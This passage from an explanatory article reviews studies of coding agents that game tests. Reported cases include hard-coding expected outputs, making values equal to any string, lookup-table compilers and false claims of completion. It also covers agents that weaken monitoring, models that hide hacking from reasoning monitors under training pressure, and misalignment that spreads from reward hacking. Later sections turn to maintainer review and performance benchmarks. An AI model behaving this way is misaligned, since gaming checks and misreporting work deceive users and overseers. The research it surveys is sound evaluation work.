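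But good faith can't explain every such pass. To satisfy a Django test that required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a value that counts as equal to any string. No reasonable user would want that, and the prompt had told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting repository tasks under that prompt.

The cheating rate also combines acts that do very different amounts of harm. In one scikit-learn task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition in an altered test and added a comment explaining why the test was wrong. The edit violated the instruction not to change tests, but it was correct and a reviewer would see it in the patch. GPT-5's universal string would remain in the program and could break other code that compares the same value.

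Confusion about which source to trust therefore probably explains much of the cheating under loose prompts, and some of it in the one-off tasks, where following the altered test might look like following the developer. It is a much weaker explanation for cheating on the conflicting tasks under the strict prompt. The acceptance rule produces the wrong result either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions help a confused agent, while one that knowingly breaks a rule also needs technical restrictions.

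### Gaming in long tasks

Agents may behave differently when nobody has planted a contradiction. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler or building a Slack-like chat service, and estimated that each would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

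A model then helped audit each run for gaming and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as an attempt, which could be as little as probing the grader or drafting a way around it. A score of 0.85 or more meant the agent had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt | Runs that submitted a bypass | Share that submitted a bypass |
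|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 57 | 52 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 55 | 44 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16 | 12 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 17 | 11 | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 1,300 | 179 | 132 | 10.2% |

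Agents attempted a bypass in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%, but none of the 132 bypasses earned a reward. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in nearly every run where it attempted one. The two Claude models made 19 attempts between them and submitted only two.

In one run, GPT-5.5 worked on the C compiler for about 500 steps, then stopped implementing the missing features and wrote code to produce the expected outputs of the visible tests. The grader's scan detected this. Attempts to game the tests used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as runs that didn't, on the same task.

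Some agents almost certainly knew they were evading the task. One agent that was rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, noted that it wasn't supposed to modify certain files and then described its plan as "a bit of a loophole. Thankfully, it's automated grading".

Gaming also varies with the scaffold. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks. Gaming accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, but 24% in Codex. A model's gaming rate in one setup may therefore not carry over to another.

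The finding that no bypass earned a reward is uncertain, because a trick that fooled both the grader and the audit would have looked like an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, and they mention that the audit could miss work fitted to the visible tests. They had also invited agents to attack the tasks before release, and fixed 12 exploits. An ordinary project's test suite hasn't been hardened this way, so a similar attempt there would be more likely to succeed.

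The behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks. Rogero describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined coding sessions with real users for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened monitoring and review. Transluce rated nearly 2% of sessions as severe cases.

### When gaming changes the measurement

Evaluators have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

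GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
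| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The same runs gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating was scored. When an agent cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring the run as a failure assumes the agent couldn't, and scoring it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

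METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It also warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

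### How training can teach gaming

Training reinforces gaming the tests because a successful bypass gets the same reward as an honest solution. The problem is worst on tasks the agent can't yet do. If an agent solves an easy task honestly in 50% of attempts and games it successfully in 1%, gaming makes up about 2% of the rewarded attempts. On a hard task where both rates are 1%, gaming makes up half. If the agent never solves the task honestly, training can only reinforce gaming. A trick that works on one test runner may also work on hundreds of other tasks, whereas a fix for one bug rarely helps elsewhere.

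*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns to care about the grader itself. According to Rogero, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program wanted. When those wants conflicted, the model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its training progressed.

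Closing loopholes during training helps, but agents look for others. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal that they intend to cheat. In a March 2025 study, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more capable model during training on coding tasks. This caught far more cheating than examining the agent's actions alone. In one excerpt that Rogero quotes, a model wrote "This hack can satisfy the test".

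The researchers then used the monitor in training, so that a model lost reward when its reasoning revealed a hack. A little of this pressure improved behaviour, but under too much the model kept hacking and stopped writing about it, which made the monitor less useful. Developers who want to keep the reasoning informative therefore have a strong reason not to train against it. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI did not do this with GPT-5.6 Sol.

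OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. OpenAI also warns in the card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Effects beyond coding tasks

Learning to game tests may change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew it could exploit.

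The model learned to hack the tests, as expected. It also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the coding tasks had asked for. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but the problem persisted in more complex tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only chats would have missed it.

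The researchers had told the model about the hacks and chosen vulnerable environments, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to hack, but not how likely this is in normal training.

Preventing the hacks avoided the wider effects, and more varied safety training also helped. The most unusual remedy was "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. One explanation is that a hack no longer breaks the rules if the prompt permits it, so training doesn't reinforce rule-breaking in general. Rogero cautions that the reasons it works are poorly understood and that later research has found gaps in the method.

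*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could have the same effect as the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They trained it on 103 contest problems with incorrect tests, based on ImpossibleBench, in an environment that let it hard-code answers or end the program before the checks ran. They used a version of the environment without these weaknesses as a control. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

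## Does an agent that can see the test results build what was asked?

An agent can get the right result for every input without changing the tests and still not deliver what the user asked for. This can happen when the tests check only a program's behavior but the user also cares how it is built, for instance because other programs will reuse its parts. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied such a task at Microsoft.

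### Porting a data table

The agents had to port the table in Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components, from React to Angular, both frameworks for building web pages. Users of the table can sort and select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The original has about 5,800 lines. Under the instructions, the agents had to build a reusable library of components that other developers could add to their own programs, not "monolithic demos".

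The 222 tests open the table in a browser, click and type, and check that it behaves like the original. A browser can't open a library on its own, so the tests need a demo, a small application that displays the components. No test checks whether the demo uses the library. The leap-year function shows what can go wrong:

```python
# dates.py: the library the user asked for
def is_leap(year):
    pass

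# demo.py: the page the tests open
def show(year):
    leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
    return "leap year" if leap else "ordinary year"
```

Unlike a page built on Patch C, the page is correct for every year and would pass any test of its behaviour, but a developer who imports `is_leap` gets a function that does nothing.

Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, with two models. Each model ran three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the 222 tests. In the second, they could run the tests at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Their prompt included an instruction to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the prompt left out that warning and included instructions to fix any failures, rerun the tests,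 and finish when the tests passed and the agents had covered what the task required.

| Model | Test access | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Parts of the library missing or unused in each run, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
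| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 (never ran the tests) | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that failed between 33 and 74 tests. The agents had written their own unit tests, but these didn't cover using the table as a user would. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough.

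Every agent that ran the 222 tests ended with at least 221 passes, so the results helped it reproduce the behaviour. They also led to much longer runs. Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes with the tests and 17 to 27 minutes without them. Even very sparse feedback can help. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for building server software, agents did better when they could ask whether their program passed the final hidden tests, even though the answer was little more than yes or no. They still fell far short of solving every task.

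### Checking whether the library does anything

Ma and colleagues checked four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they looked for working code in the library and then checked whether the demo called it. They marked the part as missing if the library had no working code for it, and marked the library's code as dead if the demo had its own code for the behaviour instead.

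In the 12 runs with test access, 8 of the 48 parts were missing and 12 were dead code. Dead code is harder to notice than missing code because the files are there and the tests pass. A user might discover the problem only after importing the library into another program, where nobody has tested it.

The researchers confirmed these verdicts with an ablation, in which they replaced a library method with one that did nothing and reran the relevant tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demo had its own resizing code. In a Claude run that had also passed all 29, the same change made 12 of them fail. Disabling each of the 12 dead parts left the number of passes unchanged. Disabling each of three parts that the demos did use reduced it.

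Eight of the 18 runs passed all 222 tests, so they would meet the acceptance rule. In four of those eight, at least one part of the library was missing or dead.

GPT-5.5 produced the most extreme case, a single 1,758-line file with no library. Its final message listed standalone components, sorting, selection and resizing as implemented.

### The two agents, and a run that never used the tests

GPT-5.5 left out or bypassed at least three parts of the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. Claude left out or bypassed at least one part in two of its six runs, both without the warning. This is weak evidence that the warning helped Claude, because even if the warning made no difference, both cases would fall in the runs without it one time in five.

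In the remaining GPT-5.5 run, the agent looked at the test program's help page but never ran a test. It worked for about nine minutes and delivered a library with all four parts, which passed 161 tests, close to what the agents achieved without access. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, rather than merely having access to them, causes the problem. This run fits that explanation, but it is only one run and was by far the shortest with test access.

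Ma and colleagues also claim that no agent used the tests as the warning asked. That seems too harsh on Claude, whose three runs with the warning produced perfect scores and demos that relied on the library for all four parts, the best outcome in the study. They base this criticism on other omissions. All three Claude runs without the tests included the file needed to publish the library as a package and 10 or 11 files of unit tests, but the six runs with the tests had neither. These omissions would matter to a maintainer, but they are much less serious than a missing library.

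### Did seeing the results cause the problem?

The contrast between the conditions is less clean than it looks in the table. Agents without the tests had little reason to build a demo, and none delivered one that the tests could run on. The researchers therefore wrote a small demo for each of those six libraries and connected it to the library themselves. These agents couldn't bypass the library in a demo they hadn't built, so the zeros in their rows partly result from this procedure. One of the six libraries had no component for arrow-key navigation, yet the researchers didn't mark that part as missing.

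The agents with test access therefore got feedback but also had to build a demo. Separating the effects of the two would require some agents to build both a library and a demo without seeing any test results. The agents with test access also got a browsable catalogue of the original components, which may have encouraged them to copy its pages one by one.

The researchers' own demos may also have affected the scores. One demo supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and removing it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148. Ma and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty at one to eight tests per run, which is too small to explain the difference in scores between the conditions.

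The study ran each combination of model and condition three times, on only one task, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. The agents were also commercial products, and Copilot gives each model its own default instructions and tools, so the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5 may not come entirely from the models.

### Measuring the gap with hidden tests

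*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares visible and hidden test results on 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads JSON data, to about 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system.

Each task comes with a written specification, visible tests and hidden tests. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. According to Zhao and colleagues, the hidden tests require nothing that the specification doesn't already ask for. They define the gap as

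Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

One task is to build a database that answers queries written in the language SQL. The visible tests check separately that the program can combine two tables (JOIN), put rows into groups (GROUP BY) and filter the groups (HAVING). A hidden test might use all three, as in this query:

```sql
SELECT departments.city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
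GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

The query counts the employees in each city and lists only cities with more than ten. In one agent's program, each feature worked separately, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the joined table. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap (Δ) of 65 percentage points. The task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one changes the hidden pass rate by about nine points.

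Across all the tasks, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Giving an agent more attempts to improve its program didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the gap grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper, the figure is about 27 and describes the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rather than a typical run. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The short and long tasks also differ in other ways. For example, most of the short ones use Python, and none of the long ones do.

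In the most blatant case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. When given one of those programs, Codex's compiler recognised the text and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program controlling the run, discarded it in favor of the agent's lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

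Zhao and colleagues work for Weco AI, and three of the four co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. They therefore have a stake in AIDE, one of the methods they compare, although the compiler example is not favorable to it.

### Why a gap need not mean gaming

A Δ above zero is hard to accept as a sign that the agent gamed the tests, although Zhao and colleagues treat it as one and call Δ the "reward hacking gap." In their results, weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if those models were simply worse at making features work together. (The researchers ranked the models by MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that is a rough guide to programming ability.) When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures to combine features, as in the SQL example, were much more common. They say these failures aren't deliberate.

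A simple model shows how honest mistakes could produce both of the main patterns. Suppose an agent keeps working until it passes every visible test, but each feature still has a probability e of failing when a hidden test combines it with others. If those failures are independent, a hidden test that combines k features passes with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. The expected gap is then

Δ = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

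With e = 0.1, the gap is 19 points for two features and 34 points for four. With a weaker agent (e = 0.2), it is 36 points for two features. If tests of larger programs depend on more parts working together, the gap grows with program size and shrinks as agents become more capable, even though the model includes no gaming.

Carlini's C compiler is a more direct counterexample. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. But the agents that wrote it had never worked against those visible tests, so they can't have gamed them. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler wrongly accepted. The hidden suite has 61 tests of this kind, while the visible tests cover only ordinary features of the language, so Δ here measures a difference between the two suites.

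Zhao and colleagues say this case shows that even human-guided development can involve reward hacking, because the compiler was developed using other tests that also didn't cover invalid programs. That stretches the term to include any failure to meet an untested requirement.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 145 contest problems, hid some of the tests, and compared hidden-test failures with direct judgements of the code. The reported percentages correspond to nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. After human review, four of these were classed as honest attempts, three as heuristics (partial methods that happened to suit the visible tests), and two as reward hacks. Another three heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests. The numbers are small, but they show that using hidden tests to detect shortcuts can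 flag honest attempts and miss some shortcuts.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking. Before counting a solution as a hack, they used a model to look for signs such as copied test values in its code.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring how large the gap is when nobody has fitted the code to the visible tests. It used two older models and took patches from one system and tests from another, so neither had been adjusted to the other. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%.

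The researchers then had the models revise patches that had failed the generated tests. With Claude, 22 more patches passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 (64%) failed the hidden tests, about three times the earlier share. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the revisions, because tasks whose first patches failed may have been harder. Still, it suggests that when models work towards visible tests, more of the patches that pass them fail the hidden tests than would otherwise.

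Withholding the test code didn't reliably solve this. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, fewer patches passed the generated tests, and more than half of those that did still failed the hidden tests.

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for feature combinations, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. A lack of feedback therefore explains some of the failures, but sometimes agents can't do the work even with better feedback.

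The gap, Δ, is also zero for a program that fails every test, and Zhao and colleagues report non-working compilers with that result. Δ therefore means little without the two pass rates it compares.

### Were Microsoft's agents cheating?

Ma and colleagues say that their agents were not gaming the tests. A correct port would pass all 222 tests, the agents couldn't read the test code, and there was no loophole that made a broken table look correct, so the test results reflected how the ports really behaved.

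But an agent can also game a sound test, by passing it without building what the task asked for. An agent that knows it must deliver a library and builds only a demo is gaming the tests. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the software that runs the tests), and then left three of the four parts out of its library. In their discussion, Ma and colleagues lean towards reading such cases as a failure of integrity, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the agents weren't cheating.

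The dead parts are harder to explain as deliberate shortcuts, because the agent had already written working code in the library, and calling it would often have taken less effort than rewriting the behaviour in the demo. The agent may have built the demo to satisfy the tests and lost track of how the demo and the library were meant to fit together. A false claim of completion in the final message could then be an honest mistake, although it could equally be an attempt to hide the omission. The researchers can't tell which, because they could read only summaries of the models' reasoning.

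The two studies therefore label failures in nearly opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues count honest mistakes as reward hacking, while Ma and colleagues excuse some behaviour that fits the usual definition of it. Δ wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it could miss the problem in the Microsoft study. A demo that reproduces the table's behaviour correctly will also pass hidden tests of that behaviour, so Δ will be close to zero even if there is no library.

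## Does a patch that passes leave the codebase better?

The tests in the Microsoft study couldn't detect that GPT-5.5 had delivered one long file instead of a library, but anyone who opened the file would have noticed. Open-source maintainers normally open the files before merging a patch, so asking them is one way to find out whether passing patches improve a codebase.

### Asking the maintainers

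For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 issues. The benchmark's grader had passed 265 of the pull requests.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any request. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

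Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their project's past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept patches for 34% of a model's tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores stay the same because every human patch passes the grader. METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the grader, and a small check of 31 such patches mostly supported this.

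On average, the grader's scores were 34.9 points above the maintainers' acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points above them after it. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the grader and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%:

58 − 23 = 35

58 − 23/0.68 ≈ 58 − 34 = 24

The maintainers would have merged about 40% of the passing patches (23 of 58), compared with 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for the human merge rate, the share they would have rejected is about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

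The adjustment rests on only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's own intervals omit this uncertainty. The gap would be about 15 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. Some maintainers may also have recognised human patches that their project had already merged, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap, but no plausible baseline would eliminate it.

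Its size ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference may come from that reviewer's standards rather than the project's.

### Why they said no

The maintainers put most rejections into one of three groups. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and others worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. The first two groups are false passes, which better tests of behaviour could in principle catch, but such tests wouldn't catch the third group.

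The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the grader on many tasks that had previously failed, but with poor code, so the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

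A request for changes doesn't mean the patch would make the codebase worse. The maintainer may want one function renamed, and users who keep hitting a crash would probably prefer a clumsy fix to none. METR therefore also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable. Counting patches that were more than 80% of the way there as successes barely changed the adjusted results, so patches that needed only small finishing touches don't explain most of the gap.

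### What the study can't settle

The grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rates, which might suggest that agents are improving faster at passing tests than at writing good patches. The evidence is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval includes zero, and the trend comes from only five models. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the best model when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the difference has the opposite sign.

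METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. METR also used old versions of the repositories, so the maintainers had to work without continuous integration, the automatic builds, tests and style checks that projects run on every change.

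The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that excitement about coding agents in the following months centred on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5.

In an August 2025 METR study, now mainly of historical interest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four passing patches all lacked adequate tests, and three had poor or missing documentation. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, while the original human work had taken 1.3 hours per task.

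### The nearest thing to a repeat

METR doesn't appear to have repeated the maintainer study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Tests check behaviour, while a model grades qualities such as readability.

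Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points, so each model's share of patches that cleared them all is at least as high as its score.

These results show that current agents often fall short of what a maintainer would accept, but they don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. The scores don't separate patches that work but are badly written from patches that don't work. The tasks are also deliberately hard. In 80% of them, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, which suggests that the benchmark is stricter than everyday review. Cognition planned to keep the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check the grading.

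### Refactoring has no failing test

The acceptance rule also fails to recognise some changes that nearly every maintainer would welcome. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, usually to make it easier to understand or change. Suppose the calendar program still has its original bug, and two functions contain the same faulty rule:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
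    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

def days_in_year(year):
    return 366 if year % 4 == 0 else 365
```

The test suite checks both functions for 2023 and 2024, and all four tests pass. A programmer notices the duplication and moves the rule into a function of its own:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if is_leap(year) else 28

def days_in_year(year):
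    return 366 if is_leap(year) else 365
```

The same four tests pass again. Nothing failed before the change, so the set of fail-to-pass tests, F, is empty, and the acceptance rule requires only that the pass-to-pass tests in P still pass. Let π₀ be the empty patch, which changes nothing. Every test in P passes on the unchanged code by definition, so

if F is empty, A(π₀) = 1.

The repository meets the stopping criterion before the agent starts. A patch that copied the faulty rule into a third function would also meet it.

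More tests of behaviour wouldn't help, because a pure refactoring doesn't change the program's behaviour and so can't make a failing behavioural test pass.

The refactoring helps when somebody reports that the program returns 29 days for February 1900. In the duplicated version, an agent can correct `days_in_february`, pass a new test for that month and stop, even though `days_in_year` still returns 366 for 1900. In the refactored version, correcting `is_leap` fixes both functions. Agents miss the second copy often enough that Cognition has grading criteria for whether an agent fixed the same bug in related code that the request didn't mention.

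A test can inspect the code's structure instead of its behaviour. A test that counts occurrences of `year % 4` would fail on the duplicated version and pass on the refactored one. But an agent could pass it by rewriting one copy as `year // 4 * 4 == year`, which does the same check and leaves the duplication in place. The test would also pass if the refactoring were confusing.

Benchmarks that follow SWE-bench's design leave out refactoring. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* includes a change only if it fixes a bug or adds a feature and makes a failing test pass. Scale Labs tests refactoring separately in *SWE Atlas*, which describes it as restructuring code for readability and maintainability while preserving behaviour. A high score on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore little evidence of whether an agent can refactor.

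The same problem affects training. If the acceptance rule supplies the reward, a patch that fixes a bug and removes duplication gets the same reward of 1 as one that fixes the bug and adds duplication. Training therefore doesn't favor the cleaner patch unless another part of the training rewards it.

Adding tests to untested code is another improvement that doesn't start with a failure, because a good new test passes on working code straight away. It is easier to check than refactoring, though. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), an agent's new tests must pass on the working code and fail when the relevant code is replaced by a stub that does nothing. A model also judges whether the tests cover the intended gaps, since a test can detect a missing function without checking its output carefully.

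### What a program can measure

Other kinds of improvement can be measured at least in part.

| Improvement | What a program can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Running time and memory use on a chosen workload | Whether the workload is realistic and the gain is worth the added complexity |
| Security | Whether a known attack still works | Which attacks to prepare for, and whether the fix covers their variants |
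| Simplification | Lines of code, number of branches, amount of duplication | Whether people find the code easier to understand, and whether anyone needed what the patch removed |
| Documentation | Whether it exists and its examples run | Whether it is accurate, clear and useful |
| Architecture | Which parts depend on each other, and which files a patch changes | Whether the design suits the changes people are likely to want |

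### Performance

Two patches that resolve the same issue can run at very different speeds, yet both score 1 under the acceptance rule. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares the speed of such patches by running each issue's fail-to-pass test many times, choosing the number of repetitions so that the fastest patch takes four to eight seconds.

A speed requirement can become a fail-to-pass test if somebody chooses a workload and a threshold, such as "this report must finish within two seconds". The benchmark *GSO* (Global Software Optimization, 2025) applies this idea by giving an agent a codebase and a script to speed up. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the speedup from a human programmer's optimisation. Stanford AIMS Lab's results page, *GSO*, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, though both models now have successors.

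The threshold makes this different from an ordinary regression test. GSO's leaderboard lets readers lower the threshold, and at 0% a patch only has to be correct, so leaving the code unchanged would succeed.

Running times vary even when the code doesn't, because other programs compete for the processor and its memory. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a similar benchmark, accepts a task only if the human patch cuts the average running time by more than two standard deviations of the new running time. If a patch cuts a workload from 100 milliseconds to 97 and the new times have a standard deviation of 2, the benchmark rejects the task because the reduction of 3 is below the required 4. *SWE-Opt* (2026) also repeats its measurements in several fresh containers, because running times differ between containers as well as within one.

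These precautions don't always work on other computers. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the human patches from three benchmarks, three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human patch was faster than the old code in all 12 reruns | Human patch met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 reruns | Median change in running time |
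|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but its typical human patch made almost no difference to speed, so even slight variation could hide the effect. The benchmark times a project's existing unit tests, which may barely use the code that the patch made faster. GSO's human patches usually produced large gains, but it requires a minimum speedup on every timing test in a task, so one weak result disqualifies the task.

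A model's rank also depends on how the benchmark combines its results. GPT-5 ranked seventh of eight on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency, although the two benchmarks measure much the same skill. SWE-fficiency's averaging method heavily penalises very slow or broken patches, so one complete failure can outweigh matching the human patch on all 497 other tasks.

When the target is clear, though, agents do well. Chen, Sun and colleagues looked at ten sets of published results for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose human patches passed every rerun. At least one agent matched or beat the human patch on 384 of the tasks, and at least one sped up the original code on 449. These figures take the best of ten results, so they are weak evidence of what a user would get from a single run. They suggest that a test-based criterion can cover performance once somebody has chosen a workload.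 In ordinary work, finding which part of a program is slow, and for whom, is often most of the job.

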